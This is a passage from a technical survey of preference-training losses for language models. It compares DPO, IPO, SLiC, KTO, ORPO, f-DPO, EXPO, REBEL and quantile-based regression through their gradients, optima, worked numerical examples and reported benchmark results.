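Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, about the sum over tokens. In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, they observe that DPO derives its loss for whole responses and only afterwards assumes that the policy generates them token by token. This assumption does not restrict the rewards that DPO can represent in principle, because any distribution over finite responses is a product of next-token probabilities.

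Oi and colleagues give their own proof that token-by-token models can represent any reward, but it uses a weaker notion of equivalence than DPO needs. They allow each token's reward to shift by an amount that depends on the tokens before it, and these shifts do not cancel once two responses have diverged. In the two-token example, if the whole reward is assigned to the last token, their construction gives a gap of 0.380 between AA and BA instead of the true gap of 1. The 2024 derivation avoids this error because its value terms carry the future reward back to the first token.

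Real networks are more restricted than this argument assumes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses rewards computed from a model's internal features. Responses with the same features must receive the same reward. In DPO, this restriction applies to every prefix. If two prefixes have the same features, the network must predict the same next tokens after both, and a sum of token log-ratios cannot represent a reward that treats their continuations differently.

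Better features do not help when the preferences are inconsistent. In an example from Dong and colleagues, annotators prefer the first of three responses to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability two thirds. Each preference requires a reward gap of $\log 2 = 0.693$, but the gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. If the dataset contains each comparison equally often, the best fit gives all three responses equal rewards, so DPO leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the reference policy. Pooling annotators who disagree can produce such cycles even if each annotator is consistent. A separate reward model would fail in the same way, because it also gives each response a single number.

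## What changes when a different function is applied to the log-ratio?

DPO applies the logistic loss to the margin, but many other functions also favour a larger margin. The choice of function determines how strongly training increases the margin at each value and whether the increase ever stops. The logistic loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, so a pair on which all annotators agree has no finite optimum. Other losses set a target for the margin or are computed on each response separately.

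### Generalised preference optimisation

Fitting a reward model is a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one people prefer. Statisticians have many loss functions for such problems, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that they carry over to preference training. Let $u = \beta m$ be the scaled margin, which is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Generalised preference optimisation (GPO) minimises

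$$\mathcal{L} = f(u)$$

where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downward at $u = 0$, so that training begins by raising the margin. The gradient weight is $-\beta f'(u)$ for the chosen response and $+\beta f'(u)$ for the rejected one, so the two are always equal and opposite.

The logistic function gives DPO, the hinge function gives SLiC, and the squared function gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The GPO version of SLiC compares log-ratios instead of the plain log-probabilities described earlier, and it leaves out the original method's supervised term. The table shows $-f'(u)$, the push towards a larger margin.

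| Loss | $f(u)$ | $u=-2$ | $u=0$ | $u=2$ | $u=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(u-1)^2$ | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Truncated squared | $\max(0, 1-u)^2$ | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-u}$ | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | $1/(1+e^{u})^2$ | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |

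The logistic loss pushes the margin up less as the margin grows, but never stops. The hinge loss pushes at a constant strength until the margin reaches its target, then stops. The squared loss has the same target, but pulls the margin back if it overshoots. The squared and exponential losses push hardest on badly misordered pairs, some of which are labelling errors, while the Savage loss pushes less at $u=-2$ than at zero, which makes it more robust to wrong labels. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss with the convex ones, but it is not convex because it flattens out at very negative margins.

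The function also decides what the policy learns when annotators disagree. If a fraction $p$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is $p f(u) + (1-p) f(-u)$. Its minimum is at $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the logistic loss, at $2p-1$ for the squared loss, and at 1 for the hinge loss whenever $p$ is above one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best margins are:

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
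|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 | 10 or more |

SLiC therefore learns which response the majority prefers but not by how much. Tang and colleagues prove that each GPO loss has the same optimum as a two-stage procedure that fits a reward with the same classification loss, then maximises that reward minus the KL penalty. So changing $f$ is equivalent to changing the reward.

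### IPO's argument against the logistic loss

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the competing responses, $\tau$ is the KL coefficient, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the RLHF objective. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-odds by 2.3, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increases them by only 1.4. At a preference probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite, so no KL coefficient can offset them.

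IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's reward is then its average win rate against $\mu$, and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\text{win rate}/\tau}$. Win rates lie between zero and one, so the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$. The resulting loss, $(m - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$, equals the squared loss with $\beta = 2\tau$ up to a constant factor. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) points out that the derivation does not use the Bradley-Terry model.

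Suppose the first of three responses always beats the other two, the second always beats the third, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. DPO's loss keeps falling as the first response's probability approaches one, for any $\beta$. IPO with $\beta = 1$ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. But with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives the first response a probability of 0.999, so a finite target doesn't by itself prevent a nearly deterministic policy.

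RLHF has the same unbounded objective, but its reward model usually assigns finite rewards because it does not fit the data perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the argument that DPO loses this source of regularisation by removing the reward model.

Many datasets contain a single label for each pair, so every observed preference is unanimous. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that the lowest possible DPO loss is then independent of the reference policy for every $\beta$. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, its log-ratio goes to minus infinity and the loss goes to zero, whatever probability the reference policy gave it.

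### Early stopping and label smoothing

In practice, training ends while the margin is still finite. Suppose the margin rises at a rate proportional to its gradient weight. Then $u + e^u$ grows linearly with training time, so beyond small margins every tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to $u$, or 23 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$. This agrees with the finite margins Kruzhilov measured. We can therefore infer little from an infinite optimum about a policy after one or two passes through the data.

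Early stopping weakens the link between DPO and RLHF. Hu and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF with the optimal reward can give different policies under the same constraint on the policy, such as a limited number of training steps. They tested this on a problem with three responses by adding the same penalty to both objectives. The two policies agreed without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew. DPO may still work well under such a constraint, but good results are not evidence that it has found the RLHF optimum.

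Label smoothing removes the infinite optimum directly. It treats every label as wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(u) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-u), \qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = \sigma(-u) - \varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push reaches zero at $u = 2.2$, which is a margin of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. Beyond that point the push is negative and reduces the margin, but only weakly. At $u = 5$ it is −0.09, compared with −8 for the squared loss. IPO's argument therefore supports giving the margin a finite target, which does not require the squared loss.

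*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO's squared loss can reach zero on a pair that the policy still orders wrongly. In the running example, the reference policy's log-probability for the chosen response A was 0.86 below that for B. With a target margin of 0.5, A is still 0.36 below B when the loss is zero. Jiang and colleagues add that IPO shares DPO's weakness of controlling only the ratio of the two probabilities.

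*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimum, which shows that it also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Suppose people prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 95% of the time. If $\mu$ produces Z 10% of the time and splits the rest equally between X and Y, X has an average win rate of 0.56 and Y has 0.50. If it produces Z 80% of the time, X has 0.59 and Y has 0.85. In the second case IPO favours Y, even though most people prefer X to Y.

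### Small margins

While the margin is small, any smooth loss is close to its second-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(u) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,u + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,u^2$$

In the second-order expansion of the loss around $u = 0$, the linear term raises the margin and the quadratic term pulls it toward zero, where the policy matches the reference. For the logistic loss, the expansion is $\log 2 - u/2 + u^2/8$, which equals $\frac{1}{8}(u-2)^2$ plus a constant. DPO therefore initially behaves like a squared loss with its target at $u = 2$ instead of IPO's $u = 1$. In general, a loss with coefficient $\beta$ initially behaves like IPO with coefficient $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$, which is $\beta/2$ for DPO.

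At $u = 1$ the expansion predicts a push of 0.25, close to the true 0.27. At $u = 5$ it predicts −0.75, but the true push is still slightly positive. The expansion doesn't describe the hinge loss, whose second derivative at zero is zero, so nothing restrains the margin under that loss until it reaches the target.

The quadratic term also differs from a KL penalty when the data are offline, because it restrains the policy only on the responses in the dataset. If both responses came from the current policy, its gradient would be proportional to that of the KL divergence, for the same reason that the $k_2$ loss works in reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues measured the quadratic term and the KL divergence while training models to summarise text. The two rose together when $\beta$ was large, but the relationship weakened when $\beta$ was small and the policy moved far from the reference.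 The squared losses performed best with $\beta$ near 1 and most of the others with $\beta$ near 10, which is consistent with the logistic loss restraining the policy less. After tuning $\beta$, they found similar trade-offs between quality and KL divergence across the losses.

### Losses that score each response separately

A GPO loss stays the same if the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, $r_c$ and $r_r$, both rise or fall by the same amount. Several other losses do change, because they compare each response's implicit reward with a fixed level.

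Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. It needs only single responses marked good or bad, which developers can collect from user ratings. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as a weight times $1 - h$, where $h = \sigma(r - z_0)$ for a good response and $h = \sigma(z_0 - r)$ for a bad one. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which the code treats as a constant. The gradient with respect to $r$ is largest when $r = z_0$ and shrinks in both directions, so a good response that the policy has made very improbable has little effect on training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object that holding $z_0$ constant means training does not follow the full gradient of the stated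 loss, which could affect convergence.

The other losses considered here use pairs, although their terms for the two responses are wholly or partly separate:

- Anchored preference optimisation has a version called APO-Zero, with the loss $-\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r)$. It always raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. It has no target, but the push fades as either reward moves far from zero.
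- Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses $-\log\sigma(r_c) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_c) - \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_r)$ in its version for pairs. The first two terms give the chosen response a target of $r_c = \log 2$, or 0.69. The last term keeps lowering the rejected response, more and more weakly.
- Cal-DPO adds squared terms to a logistic loss on the margin. They set a target of $+\frac{1}{2\beta}$ for the chosen log-ratio and $-\frac{1}{2\beta}$ for the rejected one. Together these targets imply the same margin as IPO, $1/\beta$.

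The next table gives the gradient weights for two pairs with $\beta = 1$. Both pairs are ranked correctly, with a margin of 5. Compared with the reference policy, both responses have become less probable in the first pair and more probable in the second.

| Loss | $r_c=-1,\ r_r=-6$: chosen, rejected | $r_c=6,\ r_r=1$: chosen, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.007, −0.007 | +0.007, −0.007 |
| IPO | −8, +8 | −8, +8 |
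| APO-Zero, and KTO with $z_0=0$ | +0.20, −0.002 | +0.002, −0.20 |
| NCA | +0.60, −0.001 | −0.50, −0.37 |
| Cal-DPO | +3, +11 | −11, −3 |

DPO's gradient is close to zero for both pairs. IPO lowers the probability of the chosen response in the first pair, even though that probability has already fallen, because its loss depends only on the margin. The separate losses still produce updates because two responses can be in the correct order without each being at the right level. In the first pair, they all raise the probability of the chosen response.

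Fixing the level has a drawback, however, because the $\log Z(x)$ term no longer cancels when a loss is computed from one response alone. In the earlier example with a poor, a fair and a good response, the optimal log-ratios were −1.03, −0.03 and +0.97. Cal-DPO's squared terms push the fair response's log-ratio toward +0.5 when it is paired with the poor response and toward −0.5 when it is paired with the good one. A single fixed level cannot represent how good a response is relative to the alternatives for that prompt.

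### The odds ratio in ORPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) has no reference policy, so developers don't need to keep a second model in memory. It adds a preference term to the supervised loss on the chosen response, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_c - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} - \log\frac{P_r}{1-P_r}\right)$$

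$P$ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. If $P$ were the full sequence probability instead, it would be nearly zero for a long response, so $1 - P$ would be almost one and the odds would nearly equal the probability.

Response A, with token probabilities of 0.7, has odds of 2.33, and B, with 0.6, has odds of 1.5. The logarithm of the odds ratio is 0.44, so the logistic factor is $\sigma(-0.44) = 0.39$. Differentiating the log-odds adds a factor of $1/(1-P)$, which is 3.3 for A and 2.5 for B. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and A is the chosen response, the weights on the average log-probabilities are $1 + 0.13$ for A and −0.10 for B. The 1 comes from the supervised term, which provides most of the update and keeps the chosen response's weight above one. Without a reference policy, the loss does not directly constrain the rest of the model's behaviour.

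### Other divergences

The logarithm in DPO comes from the KL penalty, so a different penalty gives a different function of the probability ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The f-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\varphi(\rho_c) - \beta\varphi(\rho_r)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is the derivative of the convex function that defines the divergence. The chain rule multiplies each response's gradient weight by $\rho\varphi'(\rho)$, so the two weights no longer have to be equal in size.

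| Penalty | $\varphi(\rho)$ | Factor at $\rho = 10$ | Factor at $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log\rho$ | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | $-1/\rho$ | 0.1 | 10 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}$ | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| KL plus chi-squared (χPO) | $\rho + \log\rho$ | 11 | 1.1 |

Once the chosen response has become more probable and the rejected one less probable, further updates mostly lower the rejected one's probability under forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, but mostly raise the chosen one's under χPO. The χPO reward also grows much faster with $\rho$. At $\rho = 10$ it is $12.3\beta$, compared with $2.3\beta$ for DPO, so a smaller increase in probability satisfies the preference. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting to its estimated reward, which increases bias, and that χPO can avoid this overfitting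 with a smaller $\beta$.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) changes the gradient but keeps DPO's optimum. Every loss in its framework, Bregman preference optimisation, has its minimum at $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. One such loss is $e^{-u} - u$, which has a push of $1 + e^{-u}$. When annotators disagree, the pushes from opposing labels balance at that minimum. But if each pair has only one label, the push never falls below 1 and the loss has no lower limit, so training depends on early stopping even more than it does with DPO.

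### What no loss of this family can achieve

Hu and colleagues proved two limits on all losses of the form

$$\psi\big(\varphi(\rho_c) - \varphi(\rho_r),\, \lambda\big)$$

where $\varphi$ is increasing, $\lambda$ is the regularisation coefficient, and $\psi$ has a single valley, a condition called quasi-convexity. The family includes DPO, IPO, the other GPO losses and f-DPO. Their ideal policy produces responses in proportion to people's preferences: if 75% prefer the first of two responses, it should be three times as probable as the second.

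The first limit is that the loss cannot improve a bad policy on one prompt and preserve an ideal one on another. The formal proof gives each prompt one pair of responses and assumes that a good and a bad prompt have the same preference probability $p$. For each prompt, the average loss is

$$p\,\psi(v, \lambda) + (1-p)\,\psi(-v, \lambda), \qquad v = \varphi(\rho_1) - \varphi(\rho_2)$$

The reference policy appears only inside $v$, so the best $v$ is the same for both prompts. Improving the policy on the bad prompt requires a nonzero $v$, but this also moves the policy away from the ideal on the good prompt.

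For example, let $p = 0.75$. On the bad prompt, the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, and DPO with $\beta = 1$ triples the odds, which produces the ideal 0.75 and 0.25. On the good prompt, the reference policy already has these ideal probabilities, but DPO still triples the odds and ends at 0.9 and 0.1.

Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. RLHF with the same reward and KL penalty would also end at 0.9 and 0.1, because maximizing its objective raises the expected reward above the reference policy's. The theorem is therefore as much a criticism of the RLHF objective as of the offline losses.

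The second limit concerns the range of policies that a loss can reach. Ideally, a large $\lambda$ would give the reference policy and a small one the ideal policy. For a fixed $\lambda$, let $B(\lambda)$ be the optimal margin, so that

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = e^{B(\lambda)}\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

The ideal policy does not depend on the reference policy. The right-hand side does, unless $B(\lambda)$ becomes infinite, in which case one response gets all the probability. In the example, DPO multiplies the odds by 3 at $\beta = 1$ and by 59,049 at $\beta = 0.1$. The theorem covers any increasing $\varphi$, although this proof uses the logarithm.

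Their alternative, which they call TYPO, separates the preferences from the regularisation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is DPO's loss with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy. The second is supervised fine-tuning on responses sampled from the reference policy, which can include prompts without preference labels. On the good prompt, both terms are minimized when the two responses have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the policy keeps those probabilities for every $\lambda$. On the bad prompt, the first response's probability is $(0.75 + 0.5\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which falls smoothly from 0.75 toward 0.5 as $\lambda$ rises.

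The 2025 paper renames this approach explicit preference optimisation (EXPO) and adds a regression version. Let $q_\theta = \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)/(\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x))$, and define $q_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way. The loss is

$$\big(q_\theta - [\lambda q_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2$$

On average over annotators, this fits $q_\theta$ to a mixture of the reference policy's preference and the human preference. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the target is 0.70 on the bad prompt and 0.75 on the good one.

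These guarantees require the true preference probabilities. If a pair has one label and the model memorises it, the regression target on the good prompt becomes $0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 = 0.95$. The regression loss also has almost no gradient when one response is far more probable than the other. Its weight contains the factor $q_\theta(1-q_\theta)$, which is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ if the log-probabilities differ by 20, as they easily can for long responses.

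Hu and colleagues confirmed the theory on problems with three responses, where EXPO reached the ideal policy at a small $\lambda$ and DPO, IPO and f-DPO put nearly all the probability on one response. The evidence from language models is less clear. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a win rate of 14.6% whether it was trained with the regression loss or with DPO. After a correction for response length, the win rate was 20.3% with the regression loss and 16.7% with DPO.

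## What if the log-ratio is fitted to a numerical reward?

A preference label records which response is better but not by how much. If a reward model scores one pair of responses at 0.9 and 0.4 and another pair at 0.6 and 0.5, DPO treats the two pairs alike. Policy gradients use the size of the reward, but they require responses from the current policy or an importance ratio. Regression methods use the size of the reward without either requirement, by fitting each response's log-ratio to a target computed from its reward.

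The target comes from the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, where every response satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Let $s$ be the response's log-ratio under the current policy. The squared error, in units of reward, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r - \beta \log Z - \beta s\big)^2$$

The partition function $Z$ is the only quantity here that is hard to compute. Researchers cancel it by comparing two responses, estimate it from a group of responses, or change the reward so that $Z$ has a known value.

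### The gradient, on-policy and offline

Differentiating the loss gives the direction of a training step:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = 2\beta\,\big[(r - \beta s) - \beta \log Z\big]\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient weight is positive while the log-ratio is below its target, zero at the target and negative above it.

If the responses come from the current policy, $r - \beta s$ is the reward minus the $k_1$ penalty, and $\beta \log Z$ acts as a baseline. If the code also treats the sampled responses as fixed data, the expected step is $2\beta$ times the policy gradient of the KL-regularised objective, because the baseline averages out. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, show that $\beta \log Z$ equals the optimal policy's average reward minus its KL penalty. The baseline is therefore too high early in training, which adds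 noise to the gradient but doesn't bias it.

The same loss can be used on offline data without importance ratios. Each response has its own regression target, which doesn't depend on where the response came from, so the source of the data only affects how much weight each error gets. If the data cover every response and the policy can fit every target, the same policy minimizes the loss for any source.

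Real datasets and networks meet neither condition. The loss sets no target for responses missing from the data, and when the policy can't fit every target, the source of the responses determines which errors remain. An error in $\log Z$ is harmless on-policy, where it only changes the baseline, but offline it raises or lowers the probabilities of all the training responses together.

### Cancelling the partition function

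Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, cancel $Z$ in the same way as DPO, by subtracting one response from another to the same prompt. With $m$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\beta m - [r(x, y) - r(x, y')]\big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the pair with rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 has a target margin of 5, and the pair with 0.6 and 0.5 has a target of 1. IPO's squared loss has this form but gives every pair the same target.

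The gradient weights are $\pm 2\beta\,(r - r' - \beta m)$. If the policy generated both responses and $m$ is still zero, the weights are proportional to the advantages in RLOO with two samples, so the first step has the same direction. REBEL can keep training on the same pair because the weight shrinks as the margin approaches its target. Gao and colleagues also prove that one step of Gauss-Newton, a standard method for least-squares problems, gives the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in the policy's distribution rather than in its parameters. Their experiments used the AdamW optimiser, so this result does not describe the updates they made.

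Contrastive policy gradient, which Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same weights up to a constant factor. Each response's baseline is the other response's reward after the KL penalty. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this method to train on ratings from a judge model, because the method works with any numerical reward and needs no value function.

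REBEL collects new responses at each iteration and resets the reference policy to the current one, so $\beta$ limits how far the policy can move in each iteration, not in total. With a fixed reward, $N$ iterations have the same optimum as one iteration with $\beta/N$ in place of $\beta$.

Gao and colleagues also bound the cost of imperfect data. After $T$ iterations, the best policy found falls short of any comparison policy by at most an amount of order

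$$\sqrt{1/T} + \sqrt{C \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the regression's average squared error on its own data distribution. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a source that can be an offline dataset. $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the comparison policy and under that source. If the comparison policy produces a response half the time and the source produces it 0.5% of the time, $C$ is at least 100 and the error term grows at least tenfold. The probability ratio is gone from the update, but it returns in the guarantee.

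The REBEL paper tested its method on summarizing Reddit posts, with both responses sampled from the current policy. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, REBEL won 70.2% of comparisons, PPO 67.4%, iterative DPO 63.1% and offline DPO 53.7%. Iterative DPO is the most informative baseline because it used the same sampling and reward model but reduced each reward difference to a preference label. On this task, keeping the size of the difference raised the win rate by about 7 percentage points. With 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL won 78.1%, about the same as RLOO with four samples (77.9%) and PPO (77.6%), though both of those figures came from other papers.

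The gain was less clear in chat. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL and DPO on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses. After one iteration, REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3% and DPO's was 44.9%, but their uncorrected rates were nearly equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. A second iteration of REBEL raised its corrected rate to 50.0% but lowered its score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 34.5 to 30.4. Gao and colleagues suspect the drop came from overfitting to the training prompts.

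### Estimating the partition function from a group

Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over several responses to the same prompt gives an estimate of $Z$, but the estimate is very noisy when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\beta = 0.1$, and the estimate for a wrong answer uses the 15 other responses in its group. The wrong answer's target log-ratio is then 0 if none of the 15 is correct and −7.3 if one is.

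The objective behind Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces $\beta \log Z$ with the average reward $\bar r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(s - \frac{r - \bar r}{\beta}\right)^2$$

The target for the wrong answer now moves only from 0 to −0.67. The reference policy is again the policy that generated the batch, so the first update is a policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline.

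The average reward is close to $\beta \log Z$ only when $\beta$ is large. For a prompt that the policy solves 25% of the time, the average reward is 0.25, while $\beta \log Z$ at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.86. Using the average reward gives correct answers a target log-ratio of +7.5, which would multiply their probability by about 1,800. The policy can't reach this target because the total probability of correct answers can grow at most fourfold.

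Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out where the policy settles instead. With unlimited samples, the minimum of this loss is also the maximum of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) - \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\, \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch, $\chi^2$ is the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}} - 1)^2$ over its responses, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The shortcut therefore adds the same kind of penalty as χPO. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of $p$, the coefficient $\lambda/(2\beta)$ approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks, relative to $\beta$ itself a growing restraint. Solving the equations at $\beta = 0.1$ shows the effect. The exact KL optimum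 raises a 25% success rate to 99.99%, and the mean-reward objective raises it to 94.5%. From a success rate of 5%, the two values are 99.9% and 57%.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics problems. They used 16 updates per batch for every method except the on-policy gradient. The table gives average accuracy on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions. The ranges cover different values of $\beta$.

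| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.5 | not tested |
| Mean-reward regression | 17.6–19.6 | 42.6–44.0 |

On the smaller model, regression performed about as well as the on-policy gradient and took less than a quarter of the time per token, because it generated responses in larger batches. On the larger model, regression beat GRPO but did no better than GSPO, so the results there don't show that regression is better than importance ratios in general. When $Z$ was estimated from samples, regression was unstable and could collapse even at a much larger $\beta$.

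According to Xu and colleagues, both Kimi k1.5 and its successor K2 used the mean-reward objective. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, so the method works at large scale. The developers also changed much else, so we cannot tell how much the objective contributed to these models' success.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) estimates $\log Z$ from the log-ratios as well as the rewards. At the optimum, $r/\beta - s$ equals $\log Z$ for every response, so the average of this quantity over a group of responses serves as the estimate. Trajectory balance is a squared loss from research on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. The sum of squared deviations from a group's average equals the sum of squared differences between all its pairs, divided by the group size, so the loss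 is REBEL's loss over every pair in the group, up to a constant factor.

These losses can work with old samples. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends the approach to divergences other than the reverse KL and tests it on mathematics problems with responses that are 50 training steps old. The tests covered at least four models from the Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper's losses used no importance ratios or clipping. Standard GRPO did not work at this delay, and a PPO loss with CISPO-style clipping gave inconsistent results across models.

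### Making the partition function computable

A pairwise loss cancels $Z$, but it may lower the probability of one response even if both are better than what the policy usually produces. Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) avoids pairs by replacing the reward with its quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher.

When rewards are continuous, 30% of reference responses fall below the 0.3 quantile, 60% below the 0.6 quantile, and so on, however the original rewards are distributed. The quantiles are therefore uniform between zero and one, and the partition function is an integral:

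$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q/\beta}\big] = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\, dq = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is 2,203 and $\log Z$ is 7.70 for every prompt. The target log-ratio is $10q - 7.70$:

| Quantile under the reference policy | Target log-ratio | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −6.70 | × 0.001 |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | × 0.07 |
| 0.77 | 0 | unchanged |
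| 0.90 | +1.30 | × 3.7 |
| 1.00 | +2.30 | × 10 |

The median response loses probability because the probabilities must sum to one. The optimal policy gives 63% of its probability to the reference policy's top 10% of responses, which leaves 37% for the rest. A median response from the reference policy is therefore worse than most responses from the optimal one. A smaller $\beta$ raises the quantile at which responses start to gain probability, to 0.95 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.001$.

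Matrenok and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset in which the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. As expected from the thresholds, the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it at $\beta = 0.1$, while both lost probability at 0.01 and below. The best chat results still came at $\beta = 0.0003$. Training at such low values relies on the network generalising towards better responses that have no target, and performance sometimes improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.

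Knowing $Z$ also removes some of the freedom that pairwise losses leave. In the earlier example where the dataset compares only the good response with the poor one, a pointwise loss with the correct $Z$ sets their probabilities to 0.529 and 0.179, which leaves 0.292 for the fair response. If there are many unseen responses, the loss fixes only their total probability.

The quantile still has to be estimated from reference responses scored before training. With ten of them, the standard error at $q = 0.9$ is 0.095, and an error of that size shifts the target log-ratio by 0.95 at $\beta = 0.1$. With only one, the estimate is zero or one, so the target depends only on whether the training response scored at least as high as the reference response. The errors average out across prompts because the target is linear in the quantile. Estimating $Z$ from the original rewards takes far more samples,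 about $e^{100}$ for a usable estimate at $\beta = 0.1$ if the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

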